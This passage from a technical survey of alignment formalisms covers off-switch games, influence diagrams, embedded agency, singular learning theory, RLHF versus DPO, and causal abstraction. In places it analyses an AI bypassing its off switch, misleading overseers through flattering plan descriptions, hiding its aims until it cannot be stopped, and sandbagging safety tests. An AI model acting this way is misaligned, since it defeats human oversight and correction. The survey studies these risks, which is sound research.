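If the AI always asks first, a user with version 1.0 should refuse, because the average payoff from agreeing is −1, and a user with version 2.0 should agree, because the average is +2. The average payoff across both versions is then 1. It rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. So even an AI that shares the goals of a perfectly rational user should sometimes bypass the off switch. Garber and colleagues also find that giving the user more information can make the AI defer less.

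Recent work has turned to computing good strategies. Even a game with ten possible preferences and five actions for each player has about 30 billion pairs of strategies. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning algorithms with a guarantee for repeated games. Over many rounds, the average reward approaches at least 63% of what the best pair of strategies would earn. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. The guarantee requires that the human's preferences do not change in response to the AI's behaviour, so it does not cover one of the cases people worry about. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) instead identifies a narrower class of games that a computer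 can solve exactly, because the human's first action can reveal the goal.

### The same case as an influence diagram

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph that includes decision nodes, which represent an agent's choices, and utility nodes, which represent what the agent maximises. An arrow from a variable to a decision node means that the agent observes that variable before choosing. Researchers use these diagrams to ask what an optimal agent would have an incentive to find out, respond to or influence.

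*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines an instrumental control incentive on a variable X. Roughly, an agent has one if its expected utility would change if it could choose its effect on X separately from its other effects. In mediation analysis, this change is called the natural indirect effect of the decision through X, so the definition relies on the same cross-world counterfactuals as Pearl's mediation formula. Everitt and colleagues also assume independent errors, which is a strong assumption. Their main theorem about these incentives needs only the graph. For a single decision, an incentive to control X is possible if and only if a directed path leads from the decision through X to a utility node.

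For the off-switch case, let V be whether the action is good, H the human's verdict, D the AI's choice between acting and waiting, and U the utility. The arrows are

V → H, V → U, H → U and D → U

The graph has no arrow from V to D because the AI cannot observe V. It also has no path from D to H, so the AI has no incentive to influence the verdict. The AI may still have a reason to ignore the verdict, as it does when e is above 0.4, but the graph cannot show this because it is the same for every value of e.

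Now suppose the AI always waits but chooses how to describe its plan. This adds the arrow D → H and creates the path D → H → U, so the AI can now have an incentive to influence the human. The following cases all fit the new graph. The human's error rate is 0.3 if the description is short. The AI's utility is the action's value to the human in every row except the last.

| Effect of a longer description | Utility if short | Utility if long | Incentive |
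|---|---|---|---|
| It explains the plan and lowers the error rate to 0.1 | 3 | 5 | To inform |
| It buries the human in detail and raises the error rate to 0.35 | 3 | 2.5 | To be brief |
| None | 3 | 3 | None |
| It flatters the plan and raises approval from 54% to 90%, and the AI gets 1 for each approval | 0.54 | 0.90 | To mislead |

An analyst can therefore tell from the graph whether an incentive is possible, but not whether the AI gains by informing people or by misleading them. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not help compare the strength of incentives. To find an incentive's size and direction, an analyst has to supply the equations and probabilities behind the arrows. For the choice between acting and waiting, these again give 4 − 10e.

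A yes-or-no answer can still be useful to someone designing a system. Everitt and colleagues discuss a recommender that is rewarded for clicks. It can raise clicks by changing users' opinions, and the graph contains the path from posts through opinions to clicks. If the designers instead reward the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' original tastes, that path disappears, along with the incentive to change opinions. The designers can see this from the graph before they know any of the numbers.

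The two formalisms treat the human differently. In an assistance game, the human is a player who chooses well or badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn against replacing the human with a random event that is independent of the action's value, because waiting would then never be better than the best alternative. Carey and Everitt make the human an ordinary node, but they avoid this problem because other variables can influence that node, as V influences H above. They can therefore allow for any pattern of human behaviour. They prove that an AI does no harm on average if it obeys shutdown requests, ensures that the human asks for shutdown whenever it is needed, and can always be shut down without harm. The last condition rules out an AI that makes itself indispensable.

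The diagrams have also given researchers a common notation. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) uses them to represent assistance games, reward modelling, debate between AI systems and several other proposals. The first two sound similar when described in words, since in both an AI learns what a person wants. In the diagrams, the human's actions in an assistance game change the state of the world, whereas the human's feedback in reward modelling changes the reward.

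In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers can reward correct answers about these measurements, but nobody has measured sunshine. One possible AI reports its best estimate of the sunshine, while another gives whatever answer the developers would judge to be true. Both can perform perfectly in training. They prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest AI, even if the feedback in training is never wrong. The argument resembles Pearl's proofs that an effect is not identifiable, with the two AIs in place of the two models.

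Other papers apply the diagrams or criticise them. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) has language-model agents build a diagram of their task before they act and revise it as they go. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that the basic diagrams treat an agent's behaviour as uncaused and its utility as independent of other agents' decisions. Multi-agent versions address the second objection. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) traces these versions to work by Daphne Koller and Brian Milch that combined causal graphs with game theory.

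### Agents inside their world

Both formalisms separate the AI from everything else. The game gives it a list of moves with payoffs, and the diagram gives it a decision node whose equation it supplies from outside. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls such agents "dualistic" and compares them to someone playing a video game, who affects the game only through the controller and can hold all of it in mind. A real AI runs on a computer in the world it is trying to change. It is smaller than that world, people can copy or edit it, and its own choice is part of the world it reasons about. Theories of embedded agency aim to describe good reasoning for such an agent.

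An AI that knows its own code may be certain that it will wait, and so assign probability 0 to acting. It then can't calculate the expected value given that it acts, because that would mean dividing 0 by 0.

Logic does not remove the problem, as the five-and-ten problem illustrates. An agent can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It searches for proofs of statements about what it would get from each choice, such as S: "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0." It takes the $5 if it can prove that this is better.

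1. Suppose that S had a proof. The agent would find it and take the $5.
2. The first half of S would then be true. So would the second half, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
3. So if S is provable, S is true, and the agent can prove this much about itself.
4. Löb's theorem says that whenever one can prove "if S is provable, S is true", one can prove S.

The agent therefore proves S and takes the $5, provided it searches long enough.

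Pearl's do-operator avoids both the division by zero and the spurious proof, because do(D=act) replaces the agent's decision procedure instead of deriving what would follow if that procedure chose differently. But an analyst must know what to replace. Suppose the human decides whether to trust the AI by first running a copy of it. If the analyst changes the AI's decision but not the copy's, the model describes a world in which the same code gives two different answers. Demski and Garrabrant raise the question of what to replace when an agent has copies, and neither the game nor the diagram specifies an answer. Everitt and colleagues conceded in their 2019 comparison that influence diagrams are awkward for a system that modifies itself until it no longer behaves like an agent.

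The standard example of a dualistic theory is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. No computer could run AIXI itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI therefore does not consider any world that contains a second AIXI.

Two theories deal with parts of this problem. Garrabrant and colleagues introduced the first, logical induction, in 2016. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) explains that ordinary probability theory assumes agents know all the logical consequences of their beliefs, so it has no account of how to bet on the 50th digit of π before calculating it. Logical induction treats the probabilities of mathematical statements as prices in a market. The main result is that a computer can set these prices so that no efficient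 trading strategy makes unlimited profits at limited risk. If a digit of π is too far out to calculate and the digits have no pattern that an efficient strategy could find, each possible value ends up priced near 10%.

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, is for agents too small to contain an accurate model of the world. It replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them, and the agent picks the action with the best worst case. In the off-switch case, suppose the AI knows only that p lies between 0.3 and 0.8 and that the human errs at most 20% of the time. Acting could be worth as little as −4, waiting is worth at least 1, and switching itself off is worth 0, so it waits. Agents that plan for the worst case often abandon their own plans once they learn more. Kosoy and Appel's central result is an update rule that prevents this.

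There is still no standard theory of embedded agents. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reviews several modified versions of AIXI and describes the most direct modification as "seriously neglected". One of the versions reviewed can reason about agents like itself, but it still needs unlimited computing power, so it is unclear what it implies about an agent that improves itself.

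### Singular learning theory

The theories so far describe what an ideal agent would do. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, is about which solution a learning system ends up with. Its basic objects are a statistical model, such as a neural network, and the shape of the set of parameter values that fit the data equally well.

A model with two parameters, w₁ and w₂, each between −1 and 1, shows why the shape matters. If the error is w₁² + w₂², it is zero at only one point, and about 0.008% of the possible settings have an error below 0.0001. If the error is (w₁w₂)², it is zero everywhere on both axes, and the share is about 5.6%, some 700 times as large. Neural networks resemble the second case, because many settings of their parameters produce the same function.

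Watanabe's main result connects this shape to learning. For a large number n of examples, Bayesian learning favours the solution with the lowest value of

nL + λ log n

where L is the solution's average error on the data and λ, the learning coefficient, measures how quickly the volume of good parameters shrinks as the permitted error falls. In ordinary models λ is half the number of parameters. In singular models, such as neural networks, it can be much smaller. The formula implies that learning can switch abruptly between solutions. If one solution has L = 0.02 and λ = 5 and another has L = 0.01 and λ = 20, the simpler one wins until there are about 14,000 examples, and the more accurate one wins after that.

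Feedback on behaviour cannot separate the honest weather AI from the one that tells developers what they would believe, but training may in principle still favour whichever has the smaller λ. However, the theorem is about Bayesian learning, and developers train networks by gradient descent, so applying it takes a further argument. Researchers including Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet have used estimates of λ to divide the training of small language models into stages, which is still far from predicting whether a model will be honest.

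### Do the formalisms share a target?

Despite their disagreements, Rubin and Pearl both wanted to find the average causal effect. This shared goal made it possible to prove theorems that translate between their formalisms and to show that someone had made a mistake.

In alignment, assistance games and influence diagrams come closest to the equivalence between potential outcomes and structural equations. Both can represent the off-switch case, and both give 4 − 10e once an analyst has filled in the equations. The other two families address different questions. Embedded agency theorists ask what "if I acted" means for an AI that can predict its own decision, while singular learning theorists would ask how much of a network's parameter space contains solutions that wait. One could accept all four sets of results without contradiction, but translating between them would be far less direct than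 converting potential outcomes into structural equations.

The word "alignment" itself may also refer to several things. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three ideals by asking what people want to align and with what:

| Ideal | What they want to align | With what | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | A system's measurable behaviour | The developers' intentions | A chatbot invents facts |
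| Social judiciousness | Deployed systems in their social setting | An outside moral or social standard | A recommender gets more clicks by polarising its users |
| Takeover avoidance | The goals of future, highly capable AI | Goals that do not lead to a takeover | An AI hides its aims until nobody can stop it |

Jha and colleagues argue that these ideals can conflict because they respond to different dangers. Some harms come from incompetence, as when a model repeats misinformation, while others come from a model competently pursuing the wrong goal, which is the main concern of people who fear a takeover. Training a model to invent facts less often reduces harms from incompetence. But it also makes the model more capable, and a more capable model with bad aims could be better at deceiving its overseers. Similarly, a model that better understands its own situation may make fewer mistakes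 but may also be better at deliberately underperforming in safety tests.

A second source of conflict is that developers can more easily check whether a system does what they want than whether it does nothing they would object to. Training a model so that its written reasoning never looks offensive counts as progress in reliability, but it may teach the model to hide its intentions.

The best reply is that the ideals mostly agree in practice. Jha and colleagues themselves mention that filtering training data can serve both social judiciousness and takeover avoidance with little loss of reliability, and that outside evaluations can serve all three ideals. They answer that evaluators may still test for the wrong thing, such as a model's ability to copy itself when the main concern is demographic bias. But that happens because evaluators have limited time, and it doesn't show that passing one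 test makes a model worse at the other. Jha and colleagues ask their opponents for positive arguments that the ideals are complementary, yet they leave it to future research to measure how often reducing invented facts makes a model better at scheming. Until someone measures this, neither side knows whether conflicts are common.

They also go too far in saying that no single ideal could unify the three if some interventions help one and harm another. A drug can protect the heart and damage the liver, yet doctors weigh both effects under a single concept of health. Alignment researchers don't agree on how much weight to give each of the three. Jha and colleagues think this disagreement is partly about facts, since almost nobody wants a takeover and those who give it low priority mostly find it implausible.

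If Jha and colleagues are right that the targets differ, the closest parallel in causal inference is De Lara's hiring example, where one analyst measured the total effect of gender and the other measured the direct effect. They could not have used a translation theorem to decide which effect mattered.

### The split between safety and ethics research

Researchers who pursue different ideals also tend to work with different people. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the divide between AI safety, which is mostly about controlling capable systems, and AI ethics, which is mostly about bias, fairness and other present harms. They used a keyword search and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then used the keywords to label papers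 and authors as safety, ethics or mixed, and mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

Of the co-authorship ties they counted, 83.1% were within one group. To see how much of the pattern could be due to chance, they shuffled the labels among the authors and measured again:

| | Actual labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths between the groups that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
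| The same for the best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs within five co-authorship steps of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% |

The last row is the clearest sign of separation. The first two say less than they seem to, because a few prolific authors connect most people in any such network, whatever their subject. Even the last row needs a comparison. Only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers are within five steps of each other, so an ethics researcher is slightly closer to a typical safety researcher than to a typical colleague. (For pairs of safety researchers the figure is 23.6%.)

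The 83.1% also depends on how mixed authors, who make up 51% of the network, are counted. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' ties and 68.2% of ethics researchers' ties stay within the group. That works out to about 2.8 ties within safety and 2.1 within ethics for every tie between them, so 4.9 of every 5.9 ties, or 83%, stay within a group. The 83.1% therefore fits a network of only two groups, with mixed authors either left out or assigned to one side. If they are left out, the figure overstates the split, because a safety researcher who writes a single paper on fairness can become "mixed" and drop out of the count.

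The study is weak evidence of lock-in, where researchers stay in separate groups because their colleagues do, even though they would gain by mixing. It pools six years of data, so it cannot show whether the divide is growing or shrinking. People with different aims would also write papers separately without lock-in. The study measured co-authorship, and people often read and cite researchers they have never worked with, so it doesn't support Jha and colleagues' claim that the two communities mostly cite their own work. Roytburg and Miller use the data to argue for joint conference tracks with mixed review panels, while Jha and colleagues use the same data to argue for separate pools of reviewers for each kind of alignment.

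A single theorem about influence diagrams covers a concern of both AI ethics and AI safety researchers, so formal language does not seem to be what separates the two groups. Everitt et al. (2021) define a response incentive on a variable as one that exists when every optimal policy responds to changes in that variable. Their example is a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects later grades, so an accurate predictor will respond to race even though it never observes race directly. Gender has no effect on grades in the example, so there is no incentive to use it. If the university withholds the name of the school from the predictor, the incentive to respond to race disappears. An ethics researcher would want to remove this response incentive, while a safety researcher would want to create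 one for a shutdown button. Both can use the graph to check whether such an incentive is possible, without agreeing on which problem matters more.

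## Translation results in preference learning

Alignment's closest counterpart to the theorems connecting potential outcomes with structural equations concerns the routine task of training a language model on people's preferences. The standard method had two stages. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proved that a single, much simpler stage has the same ideal result.

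### Training in two stages

It is hard to write down what makes an answer good, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Developers therefore take a language model that already follows instructions, have it write two answers to each of many prompts, and ask people to choose. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these choices in two stages.

In the first stage, developers fit a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer y a score r(y). They assume that

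P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

This is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, and chess ratings use the same idea. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that scores one point higher wins 73% of the time.

In the second stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to increase

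average r(y) − β × average log(π(y)/π₀(y))

Here π(y) is the probability that the model being trained gives to answer y, and π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gave it. The second average, the KL divergence, is zero if the two models are the same and grows as they move apart. The number β sets how heavily to penalise this divergence. Without a penalty, the model being trained could drift towards strange answers that the reward model scores highly only because nobody judged anything like them.

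The usual algorithm for the second stage is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which takes a lot of compute because the language model has to keep generating answers during training. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) adds that PPO needs another network to estimate how well an answer is going, and that it is sensitive to its settings.

### Deriving direct preference optimization

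Direct preference optimization (DPO) comes from solving the second stage on paper. For a single prompt, the steps are as follows.

1. Put both terms of the objective under one average:

   −β × average log[π(y) / (π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β))]

2. Let Z be the sum of π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, and define π\*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z. These are probabilities, because they add up to one. The objective becomes

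   −β × average log[π(y)/π\*(y)] + β log Z

3. The average is now the KL divergence between π and π\*, which is never negative and is zero only if they are equal. Since Z does not depend on π, the best possible model is π\*. It multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r(y)/β) and rescales.

4. Solve the definition of π\* for the reward:

   r(y) = β log[π\*(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z

5. Nobody can calculate Z, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels:

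   r(y₁) − r(y₂) = β log[π\*(y₁)/π₀(y₁)] − β log[π\*(y₂)/π₀(y₂)]

6. Put this difference into the formula that trains the reward model, with the language model π in place of π\*. For a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, the loss to minimise is

   −log σ(β log[π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)] − β log[π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)])

The last line is an ordinary classification loss. Developers can minimise it on the stored comparisons without a reward model or newly generated answers.

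Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, which are equally likely at the start. People prefer the first 73% of the time, and β is 0.5. In the two-stage method, the reward gap is log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. The best model multiplies the odds of the first answer by e^(1/0.5) = 7.4, so it gives that answer about 88% of the time. If we score the first answer 1 and the second 0, we can check that this is the best compromise:

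| Probability of the first answer | Average reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 88% | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

In DPO, the loss is lowest when σ(0.5 × log odds of the first answer) equals 0.73. The log odds are then 2, which is again 88%. (Neither method aims to reproduce the 73%. That would happen at β = 1, and a smaller β exaggerates the majority's preference.)

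Like the causal translations, this one must leave something undetermined. Adding the same number to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither people's predicted choices nor the best model, so that number cannot be determined from the comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, if the starting model gives every answer some probability, each family of rewards that differ only in this way contains exactly one reward of the form β log[π(y)/π₀(y)]. DPO can therefore represent any preferences that a Bradley–Terry reward model can.

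### Unanimous preferences

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, place both methods inside a more general objective. In place of the reward it has Ψ(q), where q is the share of people who prefer an answer to an alternative and Ψ is any function that never decreases:

average Ψ(q) − β × average log(π(y)/π₀(y))

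If the Bradley–Terry model holds, choosing Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)) gives the same best model as RLHF and DPO. Here q is the probability that the first answer is preferred to the second, and Ψ(q) goes to infinity as q approaches 1. So when everyone prefers the first answer, the reward gap is infinite, and the best model never gives the second answer, however large the penalty.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose the simplest alternative, Ψ(q) = q, and call the resulting method identity preference optimization (IPO). In the example with two equally likely answers, IPO gives the first one with probability σ((q − 0.5)/β). The two choices of Ψ compare as follows:

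| Share preferring the first answer | RLHF or DPO, β = 0.5 | RLHF or DPO, β = 5 | IPO, β = 0.5 | IPO, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 88% | 55% | 61% | 51% |
| 90% | 99% | 61% | 69% | 52% |
| 99% | 99.99% | 71% | 73% | 52% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 73% | 52% |

Unanimity is common in small samples. If 80% of people prefer an answer, three judges will all choose it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and with one judge per pair every comparison is unanimous. In practice a reward model rarely learns an infinite gap, because developers keep it from fitting the data too closely. The second stage then starts from moderate scores, so the penalty still works. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. The ideal versions of the two methods are equivalent, but imperfect fitting makes RLHF safer in this case.

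The experiments behind IPO used only three or four possible answers and no language models, but they show the problem clearly. When one answer won all its comparisons, DPO's probability for it went to 1 at every penalty strength tested, and the probability for an answer that had never won went to 0.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also prove that RLHF and DPO agree even when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, provided some finite set of rewards fits the data best. For example, if people always prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, the best-fitting rewards are all equal. Both methods then leave the starting model unchanged, although people have strong preferences about every pair. So agreement between the two methods isn't evidence that either has captured what people want.

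### Weak models and poor starting points

The derivation assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward and that the language model can represent π\*. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, ask what happens with unlimited data when one or both cannot:

| | Reward model is adequate | Reward model is too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Language model is adequate | Equal | DPO is at least as good |
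| Language model is too weak | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

When only the language model is too weak, RLHF still learns the right reward and finds the best language model possible within that limit, while DPO may find a worse one. When only the reward model is too weak, RLHF passes the reward model's errors on to the language model, and DPO avoids them.

With limited data, DPO has a further disadvantage. A reward model scores finished answers, but a language model chooses one word at a time, so it has to learn how well each opening is likely to turn out. This likely outcome depends on the starting model as well as the reward, so it can be complicated even if the reward is simple. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-word answers in which the reward for the first word depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, the error of a suitable reward model shrinks like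 k log(d)/n, while DPO's shrinks like d/n.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the equivalence also depends on the starting model. Suppose 73% of people prefer one of two answers, but the starting model gives that answer only 5% of the time. With β = 0.5, training multiplies its odds by 7.4, which raises its probability to 28%, so the trained model still usually gives the answer people like less. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO then optimises a different objective from RLHF. This seems mistaken, because the derivation doesn't require the preferred answer to end up more likely, and the best RLHF model gives it the same 28% probability. They concede that RLHF also favours the rejected answer in such cases, but regard this as the right trade-off for its objective. The example is better evidence against the objective the two methods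 share. Their remedy, a constraint that makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones, changes that objective.

### How the methods compare in practice

Early results favoured DPO. Rafailov and colleagues trained models to summarise forum posts and had GPT-4 compare their summaries with ones written by people. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. Human judges who compared the two directly chose DPO's 58% of the time. The largest models in these experiments had 6 billion parameters.

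Later comparisons were less favourable to DPO. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reports two 2024 studies in which RLHF could beat DPO when researchers tuned PPO carefully. It adds that PPO remains hard to stabilise and that DPO tends to over-optimise its reward less.

Shi and colleagues think their theory explains both sets of results. Rafailov and colleagues had used a fairly weak reward model in a test of writing positive film reviews, and the theory says DPO should win in that case. But DPO also beat a version of PPO that received the true reward, so PPO must have had other problems, such as poor optimisation. Shi and colleagues' own experiments, on a model with 774 million parameters, fit the theory better. RLHF won when they froze half of the language model's layers, and DPO won when they weakened the reward model. With only a few thousand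 comparisons, a separate reward model learned people's preferences more accurately than DPO did.

Online DPO is a middle way between the two methods, in which the model keeps producing new answers for comparison during training. Shi and colleagues prove that it can beat both when the reward model and the language model are too weak in the same way, but that it cannot compensate when only the language model is too weak.

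The leading laboratories rarely publish complete training recipes, so it is hard to know which method each one uses now. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert describes researchers' enthusiasm moving from variants of DPO in 2024 to reinforcement learning in 2025 and tool use in 2026. This suggests that DPO did not replace reinforcement learning, although it is weak evidence about any particular laboratory.

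### Reward-rational choice

Three years before DPO, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, had proposed a formalism that covers many more kinds of feedback. They treat whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options, and assume that better options are more likely:

P(person chooses c) = e^(k r(c)) / Σ e^(k r(c′))

The sum is over all the options c′, and k measures how reliably people choose the better one. To use the formula, an analyst has to specify the options and the robot behaviour each one stands for.

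| Feedback | Options | What the person's choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours on show | The one they pick |
| Demonstration | Everything they could have demonstrated | What they demonstrate |
| Switching the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Stopping there instead of carrying on |
| Instruction | Every instruction they might have given | Any behaviour that fits the instruction |
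| Punishment | Reward or punishment | The behaviour they had expected instead |
| The state of a room | Every state they could have left it in | Any past that leads to that state |

For a comparison with k = 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model, so the first stage of RLHF is a special case. The formula also lets a robot combine different kinds of evidence. Suppose that, as in the off-switch game, it gives an action a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10, and that k is 0.1. A person would have a 27% chance of switching the robot off if the action is good and a 73% chance if it is bad. After being switched off, the robot should lower its probability that the action is good from 60% to 36%. If the person later compares the action with doing nothing and chooses doing nothing, the same calculation lowers that probability to 17%.

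Jeon and colleagues also used the formalism to choose which feedback to ask for. In their simulations, demonstrations were most informative at first, and comparisons became more useful once the robot had a rough estimate of what people wanted.

Unlike the DPO result, this unification sometimes changes the methods it covers. An earlier method for learning from the state of a room summed the probabilities of all the pasts that could have produced that state. Jeon and colleagues instead average the rewards of those pasts before applying the exponential. With k = 1 and two possible pasts with rewards 0 and 2, the earlier method adds e⁰ and e², while theirs uses e¹. They acknowledge that the two methods would agree only if a linear function replaced the exponential.

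The assumption that people choose approximately well is also doubtful. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, call this assumption "a big limitation" of learning from demonstrations, because the person may still be learning the task. They prove that an observer can infer such a learner's goals in some cases, and that no guarantee is possible in others.

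### Does lower cost explain the difference in uptake?

DPO spread widely. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it "catalyzed an entire academic movement". By 2025 it had its own survey, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), and *Natural Language Processing* (2026), a practical coursebook, teaches it alongside reward modelling and PPO. *Japanese Handwriting Generation Based on Human Preference Feedback Using Direct Preference Optimization* (Kuwata et al., 2026) applies it outside language models. Papers such as *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) and *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) cite reward-rational choice, but it does not seem to have become a standard way to train models. These examples don't measure the difference in adoption, but it is probably large.

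The obvious explanation is that DPO simplified work developers were already doing by removing a network and a difficult algorithm. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes DPO's popularity to good performance and simple implementation. Jeon and colleagues offered a way to survey existing methods and interpret new kinds of feedback, but they note that the calculations their formula requires are "often intractable", so adopting it in full could make training require more computation.

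Other methods took as little compute as DPO but worked badly. Rafailov and colleagues found that training only on the preferred answers hardly improved summaries. Raising the probability of preferred answers and lowering that of rejected ones, without further adjustment, could make a model degenerate. DPO avoids this by giving each comparison a weight, which is large while the model ranks the two answers wrongly and shrinks as it corrects the mistake. This weight follows from the derivation, so the translation result contributed to the method's design as well as showing that the shortcut was legitimate.

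The timing also suggests that cost doesn't fully explain DPO's adoption. According to Lambert, DPO appeared in May 2023, but researchers didn't find suitable data and settings, including surprisingly low learning rates, until about the autumn. The method was no cheaper by then, but it took off once models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 had shown that it worked. Imbens had asked the advocates of causal graphs for convincing examples of this kind.

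DPO also met a more immediate demand, because in 2023 many groups were trying and failing to reproduce RLHF and could use a simpler version. Jeon and colleagues wrote mainly about robots, and when developers collect only comparisons, their formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. Those developers already had that model, so even a free, easy-to-use implementation would have changed little for them. DPO needed no new data and hardly any new notation, much as target trial emulation let epidemiologists work from a familiar trial protocol.

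IPO would make a fairer comparison, since it costs about as much to run as DPO, uses the same data and corrects a known fault. If only cost and demand mattered, developers should use IPO at least as often as DPO. The renewed interest in reinforcement learning in 2025 suggests that researchers will also return to a more expensive method when they expect better results.

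## Causal abstraction as a common language for interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to find out what a trained model computes. Their methods include activation patching, ablation, sparse autoencoders and activation steering, and most came with their own vocabulary. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) propose that these methods all test whether some simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Ibeling and his coauthor Icard also used this relation between coarse and detailed models to reconcile Rubin's models with Pearl's.

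A neural network is already a causal model. Each neuron computes a number, its activation, from the activations in the previous layer, so the network is a set of structural equations without error terms. Researchers know every equation exactly, but there are too many to understand, so they want an algorithm with a handful of variables that predicts the same effects of interventions.

### Swapping an internal state

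Suppose a network adds three numbers x, y and z, each from 0 to 9, and always gets the total right. The hypothesis is that it first computes S = x + y and then adds z. Correct totals cannot confirm this, because a network that first computed y + z would give the same totals.

A researcher therefore runs the network on two inputs. For (1, 2, 3) the total is 6 and S should be 3. For (4, 5, 7) the total is 16 and S should be 9. The researcher then runs the first input again, but replaces the activation of the neuron that supposedly holds S with its value from the second run. If the hypothesis is right, the network will output 9 + 3 = 12.

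| What the neuron really holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| x + y | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| y + z | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| x | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| Something the network never uses | 6 |

Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. With random inputs, a neuron that holds x + y scores 100%. One that holds y + z scores 6.7% rather than 0 because the two outputs sometimes agree by chance.

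An average can hide rare failures, which matters if the rare cases are the dangerous ones. Geiger and colleagues therefore let researchers choose which interventions to test and how to summarise the results. If an example is small enough, researchers can test every intervention. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to compare two pairs of shapes, with 81 possible inputs, and checked by computer that it matched their algorithm under every swap, including more than 500,000 that replaced two internal states at once.

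Networks often spread a quantity over several neurons. Suppose the adding network has two neurons,

a = 0.6S + 0.8z and b = 0.8S − 0.6z,

and outputs 1.4a + 0.2b, which equals S + z. For the first input, a is 4.2 and b is 0.6. For the second, a is 11 and b is 3. Swapping a alone gives 15.52, and swapping b alone gives 6.48, so neither neuron holds S. But 0.6a + 0.8b is always equal to S, and 0.8a − 0.6b is always equal to z. If the researcher sets the first combination to 9, keeps the second at 3, and converts back, a becomes 7.8, b becomes 5.4, and the output is 12.

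This change of coordinates is an alignment map. Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search to find one. The method trains a rotation of the activations until swaps in the new coordinates have the effects that the algorithm predicts.

Even a perfect score may not determine which algorithm a network uses. Imagine a network with three neurons that hold x, y and z, and an output that adds all three in one step. If we replace the first two neurons' values with 4 and 5 from another input and leave the third at 3, the output is 12, as expected if the network computes x + y first. But swapping the last two neurons' values together gives equally good support for the hypothesis that it computes y + z first.

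### Existing methods in these terms

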